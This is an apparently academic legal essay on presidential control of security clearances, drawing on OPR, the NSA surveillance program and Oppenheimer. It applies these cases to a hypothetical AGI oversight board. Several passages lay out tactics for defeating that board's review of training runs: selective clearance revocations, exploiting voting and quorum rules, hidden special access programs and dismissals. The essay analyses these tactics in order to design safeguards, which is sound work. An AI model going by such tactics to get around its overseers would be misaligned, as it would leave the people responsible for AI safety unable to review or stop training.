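Bush relented in November 2007, eighteen months after the refusal and soon after Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales as Attorney General. Jarrett told Hinchey that the inquiry could go ahead. The program in its original form had ended in January 2007, so OPR could still judge what the lawyers had done, but it had lost the chance to do so while the government was relying on their advice. OPR had still not finished in July 2009. When the blog emptywheel asked about the inquiry in April 2010, the department said it did not comment on OPR investigations.

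### The access list for the surveillance program

OPR knew what to ask for because a newspaper had described the program. Before December 2005, the White House could keep even the program's existence from people whose normal duties would have covered it. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is the fullest public account. Congress ordered the review in 2008, and the inspectors general interviewed about 200 people.

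Gonzales, who was White House counsel when the program started, told them that the president wanted it to be a "close hold" and that the president personally decided every request to read in someone without an operational role. The group that ran the program was not especially small. After the first authorization, NSA director Michael Hayden gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room to explain the program.

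Very few people could review the program's legality. Until May 2003 the White House admitted only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI. They were Attorney General John Ashcroft, who approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program; James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy; and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes opinions for the executive branch on what the law allows.

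Yoo wrote his first opinion on the program about a month after it began. His superior, Jay Bybee, the Senate-confirmed head of the office, was supposed to know about every opinion it issued. The White House never read Bybee in, and he learned from the press that Yoo had worked on the program. Other lawyers in the office normally checked each opinion before it went out, but none of them could see this one.

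A second reader might have caught several problems. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main statute on such wiretaps, allows them without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests Congress had thought about wartime surveillance and limited it. Yoo argued that the act did not restrict the president in this area, but he did not mention this provision. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a leading Supreme Court case on disputes over power between the president and Congress, and he inaccurately described some of the program's activities, which are still secret.

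New readers found these flaws. Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin to replace him as Ashcroft's adviser on the program. Philbin persuaded the vice president's counsel, David Addington, to admit Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over Bybee's job, to the program. By December, Philbin and Goldsmith were telling the White House they doubted the program could continue in its existing form.

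James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, was given access to the program in late January 2004 and agreed with them. In March, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, Comey served as acting Attorney General and refused to approve parts of the program. The president's lawyer certified it without the Justice Department's agreement. Several senior officials came close to resigning, and the White House then agreed to change the program.

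Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that access matters. Three additional lawyers found serious legal problems in a program that had run for two years, and they forced the president to modify it. The inspectors general concluded that limits on who was read in had kept the department from adequately reviewing the program's legality in its earliest phase.

### When the program's overseers learned of it

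The NSA has its own inspector general, whose job includes checking that the agency obeys the law. The *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, dates the president's first authorization to October 4, 2001. The inspector general joined the access list only in August 2002, ten months later. The NSA's general counsel recalled that the president would not allow it sooner. Hayden did not remember a specific reason, but thought it had seemed too early when nobody knew how long the program would last. The agency had also changed inspectors general that spring, which may explain some of the delay.

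Once admitted, the inspector general's office sampled the files on surveillance targets, checked whether analysts had justified their choices, and found no evidence of intentional misuse. These reviews were useful, but they mostly tested whether staff followed the president's authorization, which could not show whether the authorization itself was lawful.

Oversight staff at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also did not get timely access, which limited what they could review. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps under the 1978 act, but its presiding judge was the only member who knew about the program from January 2002 to January 2006. Intelligence officials gave 17 briefings to members of Congress and their staff before the Times story, starting with four leaders of the intelligence committees.

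The secrecy also affected criminal cases. Prosecutors must give defendants certain evidence that could help them, and by 2002 the department knew that the program might have collected such evidence. It assigned the question to Yoo in 2003 and did not read any terrorism prosecutors into the program until mid-2004. In 2009 the department's inspector general was still recommending that it consider re-examining past cases.

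The government had a stronger reason to keep the access list short here than in OPR's case. It feared another attack like September 11, and a suspect who heard about the program could change how he communicated. Every additional person added some risk, but it is hard to see why telling the head of the Office of Legal Counsel would have endangered a program that 80 or 90 NSA employees could know about. The inspectors general could not establish why the White House left him out, because Yoo, Ashcroft and Addington declined or did not respond to interview requests. According to Gonzales, Ashcroft complained that it was "inconvenient" not to have his deputy or chief of staff read in. Gonzales said he never sensed that this had harmed the department's advice.

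Gonzales also told the inspectors general that the Attorney General's signature would have value for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general later examined the program. A president might want an AGI board's approval for the same reason. If only the chair could see the project's records, and only for an hour before signing, the board's approval could make the project look supervised when nobody had examined it properly.

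### J. Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer already held a clearance, so the government had to take it away. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers that Congress had created to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

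By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the committee and was only a consultant, with no power to approve or block anything and a contract that ran until June 30, 1954. That November William Borden, a former staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and the government's secrets. On December 21 Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and a longtime opponent of Oppenheimer, told him that the commission was suspending his clearance. Oppenheimer chose to contest the charges rather than quietly give up his contract.

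A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence, his lack of candor, and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which they found disturbing. The commission then voted 4–1 against him on June 29, one day before his contract expired. Its main opinion rested on defects of "character" and on his associations with Communists, not on his advice about the bomb.

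Some of this was a genuine security concern. In 1943 a friend had sounded out Oppenheimer about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer rejected the idea but reported it late, and he later admitted lying to security officers about what happened. Several people close to him had been Communists. An official applying a standard that counts doubts against the applicant could have denied a clearance on these facts in good faith.

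The Atomic Energy Commission had known about most of the allegations against J. Robert Oppenheimer when it cleared him in 1947. The main changes since then were the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the political climate and the people in charge. The commission also didn't need to revoke his clearance to keep secrets from him, since he was a consultant whose contract was about to end. "If you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period," the physicist Isidor Rabi told the hearing board.

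The hearing was also unfair. The FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and told Strauss what it learned. The board studied the FBI's file before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they could not see the secret evidence against him and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed it.

On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance because the commission had broken its own rules. Oppenheimer had died in 1967 without regaining his clearance, so her order could repair only his reputation. By revoking it, the government had lost an informed critic's advice on nuclear weapons and shown other scientists that their advice could be used in charges against them, whatever reasons the commission gave. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos,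 the laboratory he had directed, signed protests.

### What the cases have in common, and where they differ

A president took part in all three exclusions. Bush refused OPR clearances and controlled the surveillance program's access list himself, while Eisenhower ordered that Oppenheimer be cut off from secrets and left the final decision to the commission. No court ended any of the exclusions, and Oppenheimer died without a remedy. Bybee's office gained access when the officials involved changed and Philbin lobbied for Goldsmith to be given access. OPR got its clearances under a new Attorney General, after more than a year of complaints from Congress.

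The formal procedure did the most damage to a person's reputation but left the best record. Oppenheimer received written charges, a hearing and two recorded votes, so a later official could compare the commission's actions with its rules. OPR received a refusal and, after two months, a public explanation. Bybee received nothing, because he did not know there was a decision to contest. A president who wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to use the access list, at least until somebody leaked the program's existence.

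None of the three cases clearly involves refusing a first clearance to someone who has never held one. OPR comes closest in name, but its investigators were already trusted with other secrets. The cases therefore do not show how Congress or the public would react if officials delayed or denied the computer scientist's first application.

None of the people shut out belonged to a multi-member board whose members could be removed only for cause. OPR was an office inside the department it investigated. The NSA's inspector general and the lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel worked within the executive branch, and Oppenheimer was a consultant. The only such board in these cases was the Atomic Energy Commission, which revoked Oppenheimer's clearance. The law allowed the president to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

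The cases therefore show that presidents have used this power against people who review or criticize secret programs, but not that they could lawfully use it against an AGI oversight board. A board whose statute required it to read the project's safety tests could claim a need for access much more easily than OPR. Its members could also protest publicly without fearing that the president would dismiss them for it. But they could do neither unless they knew that something was being withheld. If the project moved its most dangerous work into a program they had never heard of, they could be in Bybee's position and keep approving training runs without realizing they had been excluded.

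## What would revocation do to a board whose members stay in office?

Unlike Jay Bybee, who did not know that the White House had shut him out, a board member who receives a revocation letter knows she has lost access. She keeps her office, her salary and perhaps her vote. The effect on the board's decisions depends on its voting rules, and a few words in those rules can matter more than the number of members who lose access.

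### A board of seven

Suppose the AGI oversight board has seven members and a quorum of four, so a vote counts only if at least four take part. The project cannot start a training run until the board approves it by a majority of votes cast. Because the safety tests are classified, only members with a clearance can take part. The computer scientist and three colleagues have read the tests and oppose the next run, while the other three members support it. If everyone votes, the board rejects the run 4–3.

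If the president revokes one opponent's clearance, the vote is tied 3–3 and the run still lacks approval. If he revokes two, the five remaining cleared members approve the run 3–2. He has not persuaded or replaced anyone, and the minutes show an ordinary approval by a valid quorum.

Further revocations would do little more to help a president who wants the run approved. A third would leave four cleared members and a 3–1 vote in favor. A fourth would leave only the three supporters, too few for a quorum, so the board could not approve anything. That president would therefore stop at two or three, but one who wanted to keep the board from adopting a critical report would revoke four.

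The two opponents who still had clearances could block the run by staying away, because the three supporters cannot form a quorum alone. The two would risk dismissal, though, because refusing to attend would give the president a plausible charge of neglect of duty, which is one of the usual grounds for removing a member.

The president might not have to revoke any clearances. If one opponent changed her vote because she feared losing her clearance, the board would approve the run 4–3. A scientist who hoped to return to classified research after her term would have a lot to lose, and nobody outside the board could tell whether she had been frightened or convinced.

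### Other voting rules

Each row of this table starts with the same board, with four members against the run and three in favor.

| Voting rule | Opponents who must lose their clearances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared members decide by a majority of votes cast | Two | Approved 3–2 |
| The run needs four yes votes, however many members take part | No number is enough | One vote short of approval |
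| Members without clearances may vote without seeing the evidence | No number is enough unless someone changes position | Rejected 4–3 |
| The run goes ahead unless cleared members vote to reject it by a deadline | One | Tied 3–3, so the run goes ahead |

Requiring four yes votes gives the best protection against this tactic, because revoking an opponent's clearance removes a no vote without reducing the number of yes votes needed. The drawback is that every absence makes approval harder. If three members fell ill, the other four would all have to vote yes.

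Blind voting works as a safeguard only if the excluded members are willing to vote on evidence they haven't seen. A member who isn't allowed to read the safety tests has a good reason to vote against the run, so revoking clearances might backfire on the president. But a conscientious scientist might abstain, and two abstentions have the same effect as two revocations. Even if she voted, she couldn't answer the supporters' arguments, so an undecided colleague might hear only one informed side. The government could also attack her vote as arbitrary because she cast it without the facts.

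The rule for what happens when the board does not act may be the easiest to get wrong. To keep a slow board from stalling an urgent project, Congress might let a run proceed unless the board rejects it within, say, 30 days. A president would then need only one revocation to defeat the 4–3 majority. He could defeat even a unanimous board by revoking four clearances, because the remaining three members would lack the quorum to reject anything. If inaction instead counted as rejection, the same four revocations would stop the run he wanted.

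Counting members without clearances toward the quorum would in some cases help the president, although it might also seem protective because he could then never shut the board down. Suppose five members oppose the run and two support it. To give the supporters a majority, he would have to revoke four opponents' clearances. If only cleared members count toward the quorum, the three who remain are too few, so he cannot get an approval. If everyone present counts, excluded members who come to the meeting to protest would help make up the quorum, and the two supporters could outvote the one cleared opponent.

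### Excluding the staff, or moving the program

The president could also leave the members alone and revoke their staff's clearances. The vote would still be 4–3, at least at first. But if the board relied on a dozen engineers to check the project's tests, the members would now have to read the raw results themselves or trust the project's summaries. Some might vote against anything they could not check, while others might give the project the benefit of the doubt. If just one opponent gave it the benefit of the doubt, the board would approve the run. The engineers would also be worse off than the members, because their jobs would require clearances, as Thomas Egan's did, and they could lose their jobs along with their clearances.

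Creating a new special access program would attract even less attention. The project's managers could move the run into the program and read in only four board members, the three supporters and one opponent. Those four would form a quorum and approve the run 3–1. All seven members would keep their clearances, and the three left out would have no finding against them to appeal. The managers could also read in no board members, if they were willing to argue that the work only adjusted an existing model and was not a training run under the statute. The board would then continue to vote on less important runs.

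### How long an exclusion has to last

Mark Zaid waited nine months for a judge to order his clearance restored. If the project asked for approval of a new run every three months, a member excluded for that long would miss three votes, and by the time she returned the project might have used each model to help build the next. The government expects to evaluate models much faster than courts decide cases; its 2026 framework for private models has 30-day test periods.

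A much shorter exclusion could be enough if silence counted as approval. An agency could suspend the computer scientist's clearance while it looked into a question about her, let the 30-day deadline pass, and then restore her access without ever making a final decision that she could challenge.

### Firing members openly

So far the example has assumed that the president cannot fire members who oppose him. That assumption has been doubtful for any board with real power over a government project since June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Six justices held that Congress could not bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law.

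The commission's five members served seven-year terms, and the statute let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds, saying instead that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which upheld the same protection in 1935 on the theory that the commission did not exercise executive power.

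Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the modern FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues on behalf of the United States, all of which he considered executive work. He reasoned that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises presidential power, or voters cannot hold the president responsible for what the government does. He wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". The Court overruled anything left of *Humphrey's Executor* on this point. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented with Justices Kagan and Jackson, noted that dozens of agencies have leaders whom a president could remove only for cause. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

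A board that could veto training runs in a government AGI project would be deciding what an executive program may do. A court would very likely treat that as executive power, so the board's for-cause removal protection would probably fail. The board itself would probably survive. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Supreme Court had struck out the invalid removal rule and left the rest of the statute in place. The members would keep their veto until the president dismissed them.

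A president can also get around the best of the voting rules by firing members. If the run needs four yes votes, revoking clearances cannot add a yes vote, but a president who dismisses two opponents can nominate two supporters and win 5–2 once they take office. If members need Senate confirmation, the process could take months and would draw attention to the dispute. Under the basic rule, the president wouldn't have to wait, because dismissing two opponents produces the same 3–2 approval as revoking their clearances.

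### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the closest existing body to an AGI oversight board, has already been through this. Judge Reggie Walton's *Memorandum Opinion* describes it as a nonpartisan group of experts that analyzes the government's counterterrorism programs and reports on whether they give enough weight to privacy and civil liberties. The board cannot veto those programs.

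On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House personnel official emailed two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and were dismissed, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). In May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings were unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. LeBlanc welcomed the decision, saying it restored "oversight, independence, and a quorum" to the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025).

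On July 1, about six weeks after Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, a D.C. Circuit panel that included Judges Katsas and Rao suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The board's statute did not mention any limit on removal, and the judges held that Congress must use very clear language to create one. Courts have sometimes inferred such a limit for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyzes and advises. LeBlanc and Felten warned that their removal would leave the board without a quorum and unable to do its job. This did not persuade the judges, because the Supreme Court had put similar orders on hold in another case despite the same warning.

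The D.C. Circuit also repeated the Supreme Court's view that the government faces a greater risk of harm if a dismissed officer keeps exercising executive power than the officer faces if she is wrongly kept out. A government lawyer could argue much the same about a board member who had lost her clearance. The argument might even be stronger there, because if the government later won, she would still know any secrets she had learned in the meantime.

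The case then waited for *Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported, and reached a D.C. Circuit panel in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the argument of the fired members' lawyer that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a key clause from its statute. The court had apparently not ruled by early December, more than 22 months after the emails. A president could therefore disable a board for much of his term through two dismissals and an appeal.

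### Where clearances still matter

For a board that can veto runs, then, clearance control now looks like a weaker tool than the power to fire members. A president might still prefer it. If he fired the computer scientist the week after her veto, the reason would be obvious, while revoking her clearance would keep the board full and its approvals looking independent. He would also avoid a confirmation fight over her successor.

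Clearance control matters more when the president cannot fire a board's members. *Slaughter* left open whether several bodies have this protection. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that some offices carry no executive power at all, and he cited an older case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate. Justice Thomas declined to join this part of the opinion, which still had five votes. An AGI oversight board that could only investigate the project and report to Congress might fit this description. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board resembles such a body, though its place in the executive branch and its duty to advise the president weigh against treating it as one.

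Congress would therefore face an awkward choice. The president could probably dismiss the members of a board with a veto. Members of a board that could only investigate and report might be safe from dismissal, but losing their clearances would do more damage, because such a board depends entirely on what it can read.

The Supreme Court also left room for removal protections at the Federal Reserve, to the extent that it follows the tradition of the country's first national banks, and at specialized courts such as the Tax Court. In November 2026, two dismissed members of the board that regulates credit unions sought the same protection in an argument over how closely their agency resembles the Federal Reserve (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members*). An AGI oversight board would have no eighteenth-century precedent. Congress might do better to give decisions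 about training runs to a specialized court, although the justices have not said whether its judges would be protected.

A president also cannot dismiss people who don't work for the government, such as members of the company committees planned under the 2026 AI accord, but officials could still keep classified work from them.

### Is revocation a removal in disguise?

Suppose Congress created an investigative board whose members could be removed only for cause, and a court upheld that protection. A member who lost her clearance might argue that the president had effectively removed her. Congress gave her the protection so that she could criticize the project without fear. If the president can take away all of her work without showing cause, the protection covers little more than her salary.

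The best available comparison is a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act. In early 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, halted much of its activity and began large layoffs. A union sued, and a trial judge blocked the layoffs. A D.C. Circuit panel vacated that order, and the full court reheard the case in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026), the union called the measures a "constructive shutdown" and argued that only Congress may abolish or disable an agency it has created. The government answered that these were management decisions and that there was no final agency action for a court to review. Several judges pressed its lawyer on the limits of that theory.

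The union's argument has an advantage for a board because it depends on effects. A court could see that a board with no cleared members cannot review a classified project, and it would not have to judge anyone's trustworthiness or the president's motive. But the argument is weaker if the president revokes only some of the clearances. Revoking all seven would plainly stop the board from working, but if he revoked two, the board would still meet, form a quorum and vote, and the government could cite its approval of the run as proof that it had not been shut down.

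An individual member has a harder case. She keeps her title, her pay and her unclassified work, and a later president could restore her clearance immediately. The usual statute limits "removal" and does not mention access to secrets. The judges in the privacy board's case refused to infer a limit on removal from a statute that did not state one, and *Lee v. Garland* requires a law to state plainly any limit on the president's control of clearances. A court in Washington that followed both decisions would be unlikely to read "removal" as protecting access.

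The argument that revocation amounts to dismissal may not help a board with a veto. If the president can lawfully dismiss the computer scientist for any reason, showing that he has effectively dismissed her does not show that he broke the law.

### Could losing a clearance be a cause for dismissal?

A president might also argue that he has cause to dismiss a member who loses her clearance, because she cannot do her job if she can no longer read the project's documents. This argument works against ordinary employees, as Egan's dismissal showed.

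Some officers can be removed only on grounds that Congress has listed, and no court is known to have decided whether losing a clearance is one of them. On an ordinary reading, it isn't neglect of duty, because the government prevented the officer from doing the work. Nor is it malfeasance unless she did something wrong. The government's best argument is "inefficiency", since an officer who cannot read the tests gets less done. But if that were enough, a president could get around the listed grounds by revoking an officer's clearance and then dismissing her for getting less done.

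The effect would depend largely on how Congress had written the statute. If it made a clearance a condition of holding office, perhaps to reassure the intelligence agencies, the government could say that a member who lost her clearance no longer qualified for her post. A rule meant to keep untrustworthy people off the board would then let the president create a vacancy by revoking a clearance, a decision that no court will review.

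She might at least get a hearing. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* on the president's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. The Court said the administration had failed to let her argue her case. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow. The administration had claimed that a social media post by the president gave her the chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Hears Arguments Regarding President Trump's Attempt To Remove Lisa Cook*.

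The government also conceded in *Cook* that the president could not remove a Federal Reserve governor over policy differences. A protected board member who lost her clearance after voting against the project, and then lost her office, would argue that she had been removed for that reason. She could also argue, more simply, that a court can decide whether a revoked clearance is one of the grounds for removal that Congress listed without deciding whether officials were right to revoke it. That is a question about the meaning of a statute, and *Egan* does not obviously bar courts from answering it.

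A president may have little need for the argument. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported that the justices declined, the day after *Slaughter*, to review the dismissal of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. Egan appealed to that board, and the AGI oversight board's own engineers might have to do the same if they lost their jobs along with their clearances.

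### Jensen Huang's clearance

A recent dispute over the security clearance of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, shows how little outsiders may learn about the loss of a clearance, and why officials need the power to act. Huang was an adviser rather than an overseer. In March 2026 President Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members typically receive clearances because they may advise on classified matters.

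The Hindustan Times (2026), relaying a CNN report, wrote that the Department of Energy gave Huang a "Q" clearance, which can open access to highly classified nuclear information, in 2019. He received it through the Los Alamos laboratory, which runs simulated nuclear weapons tests on supercomputers that use Nvidia's chips. Officials reassessed the clearance when he joined the council. In early December, two people told CNN that it was no longer active. Only one source said it had recently been revoked, and the reason was unclear, according to *Huang pudo acceder a secretos nucleares de Estados Unidos, según CNN* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. In late November, a CBS News headline had read *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say*. The clearance may have ended between the two reports, or some of the sources may have been wrong.

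Huang told lawmakers that he had held a clearance "in the past" and was "not sure" whether it was still active. The reports appeared while US intelligence agencies were examining whether one of his foreign contacts had links to the Chinese government. Huang has said that he never believed the contact was a spy and never shared sensitive information, and that his lawyers told him he did not have to disclose the contact on his forms. The reports do not establish that this was why his clearance ended.

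Officials told CNN that a clearance at this level generally lasts five years before the holder needs a new investigation. This would give a president another way to exclude a board member. If she served a seven-year term, like an FTC commissioner, her clearance would come up for renewal during her term, and officials could let it expire by not finishing the investigation. After the Seventh Circuit's ruling in Dored Shiba's case, a court might refuse to review that delay, as it would a denial.

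But some worries about foreign contacts are well founded, and officials often have to act before they can be sure. If an intelligence agency had good evidence that a board member was passing model weights to a foreign government, nobody would want her to keep reading the project's files for nine months while a judge considered the case. Yet suspending her in good faith would have the same effect on the board as suspending her in retaliation. If she were one of the four members against the training run, a 4–3 rejection would become a 3–3 tie, and the run would go ahead if the board's silence counted as approval.

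## Can Congress guarantee a board's access by statute?

Congress could write board members' access to secrets into the law that creates the board. Executive orders offer much weaker protection. At the May 2026 argument over Mark Zaid's clearance, the government's lawyer contended that the substance of an existing order does not bind the president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. If that is right, a president can depart from the procedures in Executive Order 12968 without first repealing them.

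Whether a president would have to obey the statute is less certain. Administrations of both parties have claimed that the Constitution gives the president control over classified information and limits Congress's power to regulate it. The Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress's power extends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022).

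### The argument for presidential control

The Justice Department developed much of the executive branch's view in response to bills on whistleblowers. In 1996 its Office of Legal Counsel wrote that a statute would be unconstitutional if its effect was to "divest the President of his control over national security information" by giving lower-ranking staff a right to pass that information to members of Congress. The office was repeating a position from an earlier Supreme Court brief.

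Two years later the department compared two bills, and its conclusions are a useful guide to drafting a board's statute. S. 1668, a Senate bill, would have let any employee give Congress classified information that the employee reasonably believed showed misconduct. In the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), a department lawyer told the House intelligence committee that this was unconstitutional because the president would lose the chance to decide "how, when and under what circumstances" Congress received the information. H.R. 3829, a House bill, generally sent a complaint through an inspector general and the agency head. In an exceptional case the agency head could block the complaint to protect vital interests, but then had to give the intelligence committees prompt reasons. The department considered this bill constitutional. In a letter,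 it objected to a later bill, S. 274, on the same grounds as S. 1668.

A board statute would resemble S. 1668 if it gave the seven members an absolute right to read everything, or H.R. 3829 if it let the president refuse access in exceptional cases, with reasons.

Presidents have made similar claims in signing statements, the written comments they issue when signing bills into law. A 2017 spending law required officials to give Congress 30 days' notice before creating a new special access program. President Trump signed it but wrote that his authority over secrets "does not depend upon a legislative grant of authority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017). He added that he expected to give the notice in most cases. In 2004 President Bush objected that parts of an intelligence reform law "purport to regulate access to classified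 national security information", according to another edition of the same report. Signing statements don't change the law, but they show officials how the president means to apply it, and a president would probably issue one for the board's statute.

The history behind these claims is only partly relevant to a board. The department's 1998 statement goes back to 1792, when the House asked for papers about a failed military expedition. George Washington's cabinet advised him that he could refuse any papers whose disclosure would injure the public, although he eventually produced them. That dispute was about what a president must tell another branch. The precedent helps the president less against a board inside the executive branch, because the project's secrets would stay within that branch. His lawyers could answer that choosing whom to trust inside his own branch is even more clearly his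 job, and *Egan* would give them some support.

### The argument for shared power

Five civil liberties groups set out the opposing view in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Zaid. They start with Blackmun's statement that the president's power comes "primarily" from his role as commander in chief. They point out that the president does not command the State Department or the Department of Energy in that role, yet both require clearances. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to raise armies and to make rules for governing them. The first argument could matter to an AGI project run by the Department of Energy. But the Justice Department's 1998 statement also based the president's power on his position as chief executive and his role in diplomacy, which do not depend on which department runs a project.

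The brief is more persuasive about what Congress has already done. One law requires the government to finish background investigations and eligibility decisions for prospective presidential transition team members before an election. The groups argue that a president could not lawfully refuse to process the other party's team. They also cite the statutes on wiretaps and on classified evidence in criminal trials.

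Congress placed its main rules on clearances in Title III of the 2004 intelligence law, one of the parts President Bush objected to. The claim that the executive branch "surely does not assert" that such statutes are unconstitutional therefore goes too far. Bush still signed the law, and agencies have worked under it for two decades. That record is decent evidence that Congress can regulate clearances, but it doesn't show that Congress can order the president to share a particular secret with a particular person.

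According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has suggested that Congress "could certainly" have the executive branch adopt new classification procedures, but this was a passing remark, not a ruling. *Congressional Access to Nat'l Security Information (2008)*, an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, traces the executive's broad claims to a mistaken account of the president's constitutional roles.

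The executive branch has sometimes accepted that Congress has some authority here. In 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel considered whether officials who revoke a clearance on the basis of a national security wiretap must tell the person what they used. Caroline Krass, then its acting head, repeated *Egan*'s language about presidential power but wrote that this "does not imply that Congress entirely lacks authority" to legislate on disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *OLC Opinion Notes Role for Congress in Classification* quotes her conclusion that Congress could generally require such notice, even for clearance revocations. The opinion made an exception for information covered by executive privilege, so a president could still withhold some information.

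### The Youngstown framework

Courts usually analyze a conflict between a president and a statute under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Jackson's separate opinion sorts presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has been silent, his power is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

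The wording of the board's statute would largely decide which category applied:

- If the law created the board and did not mention secrets, revoking the computer scientist's clearance would probably fall in the second category, and a court in Washington would follow *Lee v. Garland*.
- If it gave the board "all information necessary to its duties", she could argue for the third category, but the government would reply that a general right to information is not the plain statement about clearances that *Lee* requires.
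- If it barred every official, including the president, from denying a member's access to project information except on listed grounds, a denial on any other ground would fall in the third category.

The civil liberties groups place Zaid's case in the third category. Their argument seems weak, because the law they rely on protects government employees and Zaid is a private lawyer. A board whose access was explicitly guaranteed by statute would have a much stronger claim.

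A president can still win in the third category. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the State Department disregard a law that allowed Americans born in Jerusalem to have Israel listed as their birthplace on their passports. It held that the president alone decides which foreign governments the United States recognizes. The government would argue that the president has the same exclusive power over secrets. That argument is harder to make because Congress has set rules for access to nuclear secrets since 1946.

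A court might uphold some parts of a board's statute and reject others. Provisions that require reasons, set deadlines and ban retaliation would leave the president mostly free to judge risk himself. A provision that made him keep giving model weights to a member he honestly believed was a spy would override that judgment, and judges would probably look for a way to avoid enforcing it.

### How much did the government concede?

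At the May 2026 argument, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, said that Congress could restrict a president's authority over clearances, according to Tarinelli's *Appeals court questions Trump executive orders targeting law firms*. He named a change in the law among the remedies for an abusive revocation.

According to Law & Crime, Kambli also compared the power over clearances to the pardon power, which the Supreme Court has long held Congress cannot limit. If the comparison holds, the remedy he offered would not work.

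Kambli also did not concede any role for judges. *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the government "never wavered" from its position that courts cannot review clearance decisions, let alone restore a clearance. Neither of the other two accounts includes a statement from him on whether a statute could give judges that power. Without that power, enforcement of a law against excluding board members might depend on the officials who had excluded them. An answer given at oral argument would also do little to bind a later administration, and Kambli was about to leave the department.

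### What existing laws give overseers

The Atomic Energy Act is the clearest case of Congress regulating access to secrets. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to make energy. Under section 145, officials ordinarily may not give anyone access until investigators have reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The Department of Energy (originally the Atomic Energy Commission) must then determine that access "will not endanger the common defense and security".

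Congress thus chose both the test and the official who applies it. But section 145 exists to keep people out. If the department refuses someone, the section does not require a report to Congress or give the applicant a right to sue. A multi-member commission originally made these decisions, and Congress could similarly let an AGI oversight board decide on its own members' access. But such a body can also exclude a critic, as the commission did with Oppenheimer. And since *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss members who ruled against him.

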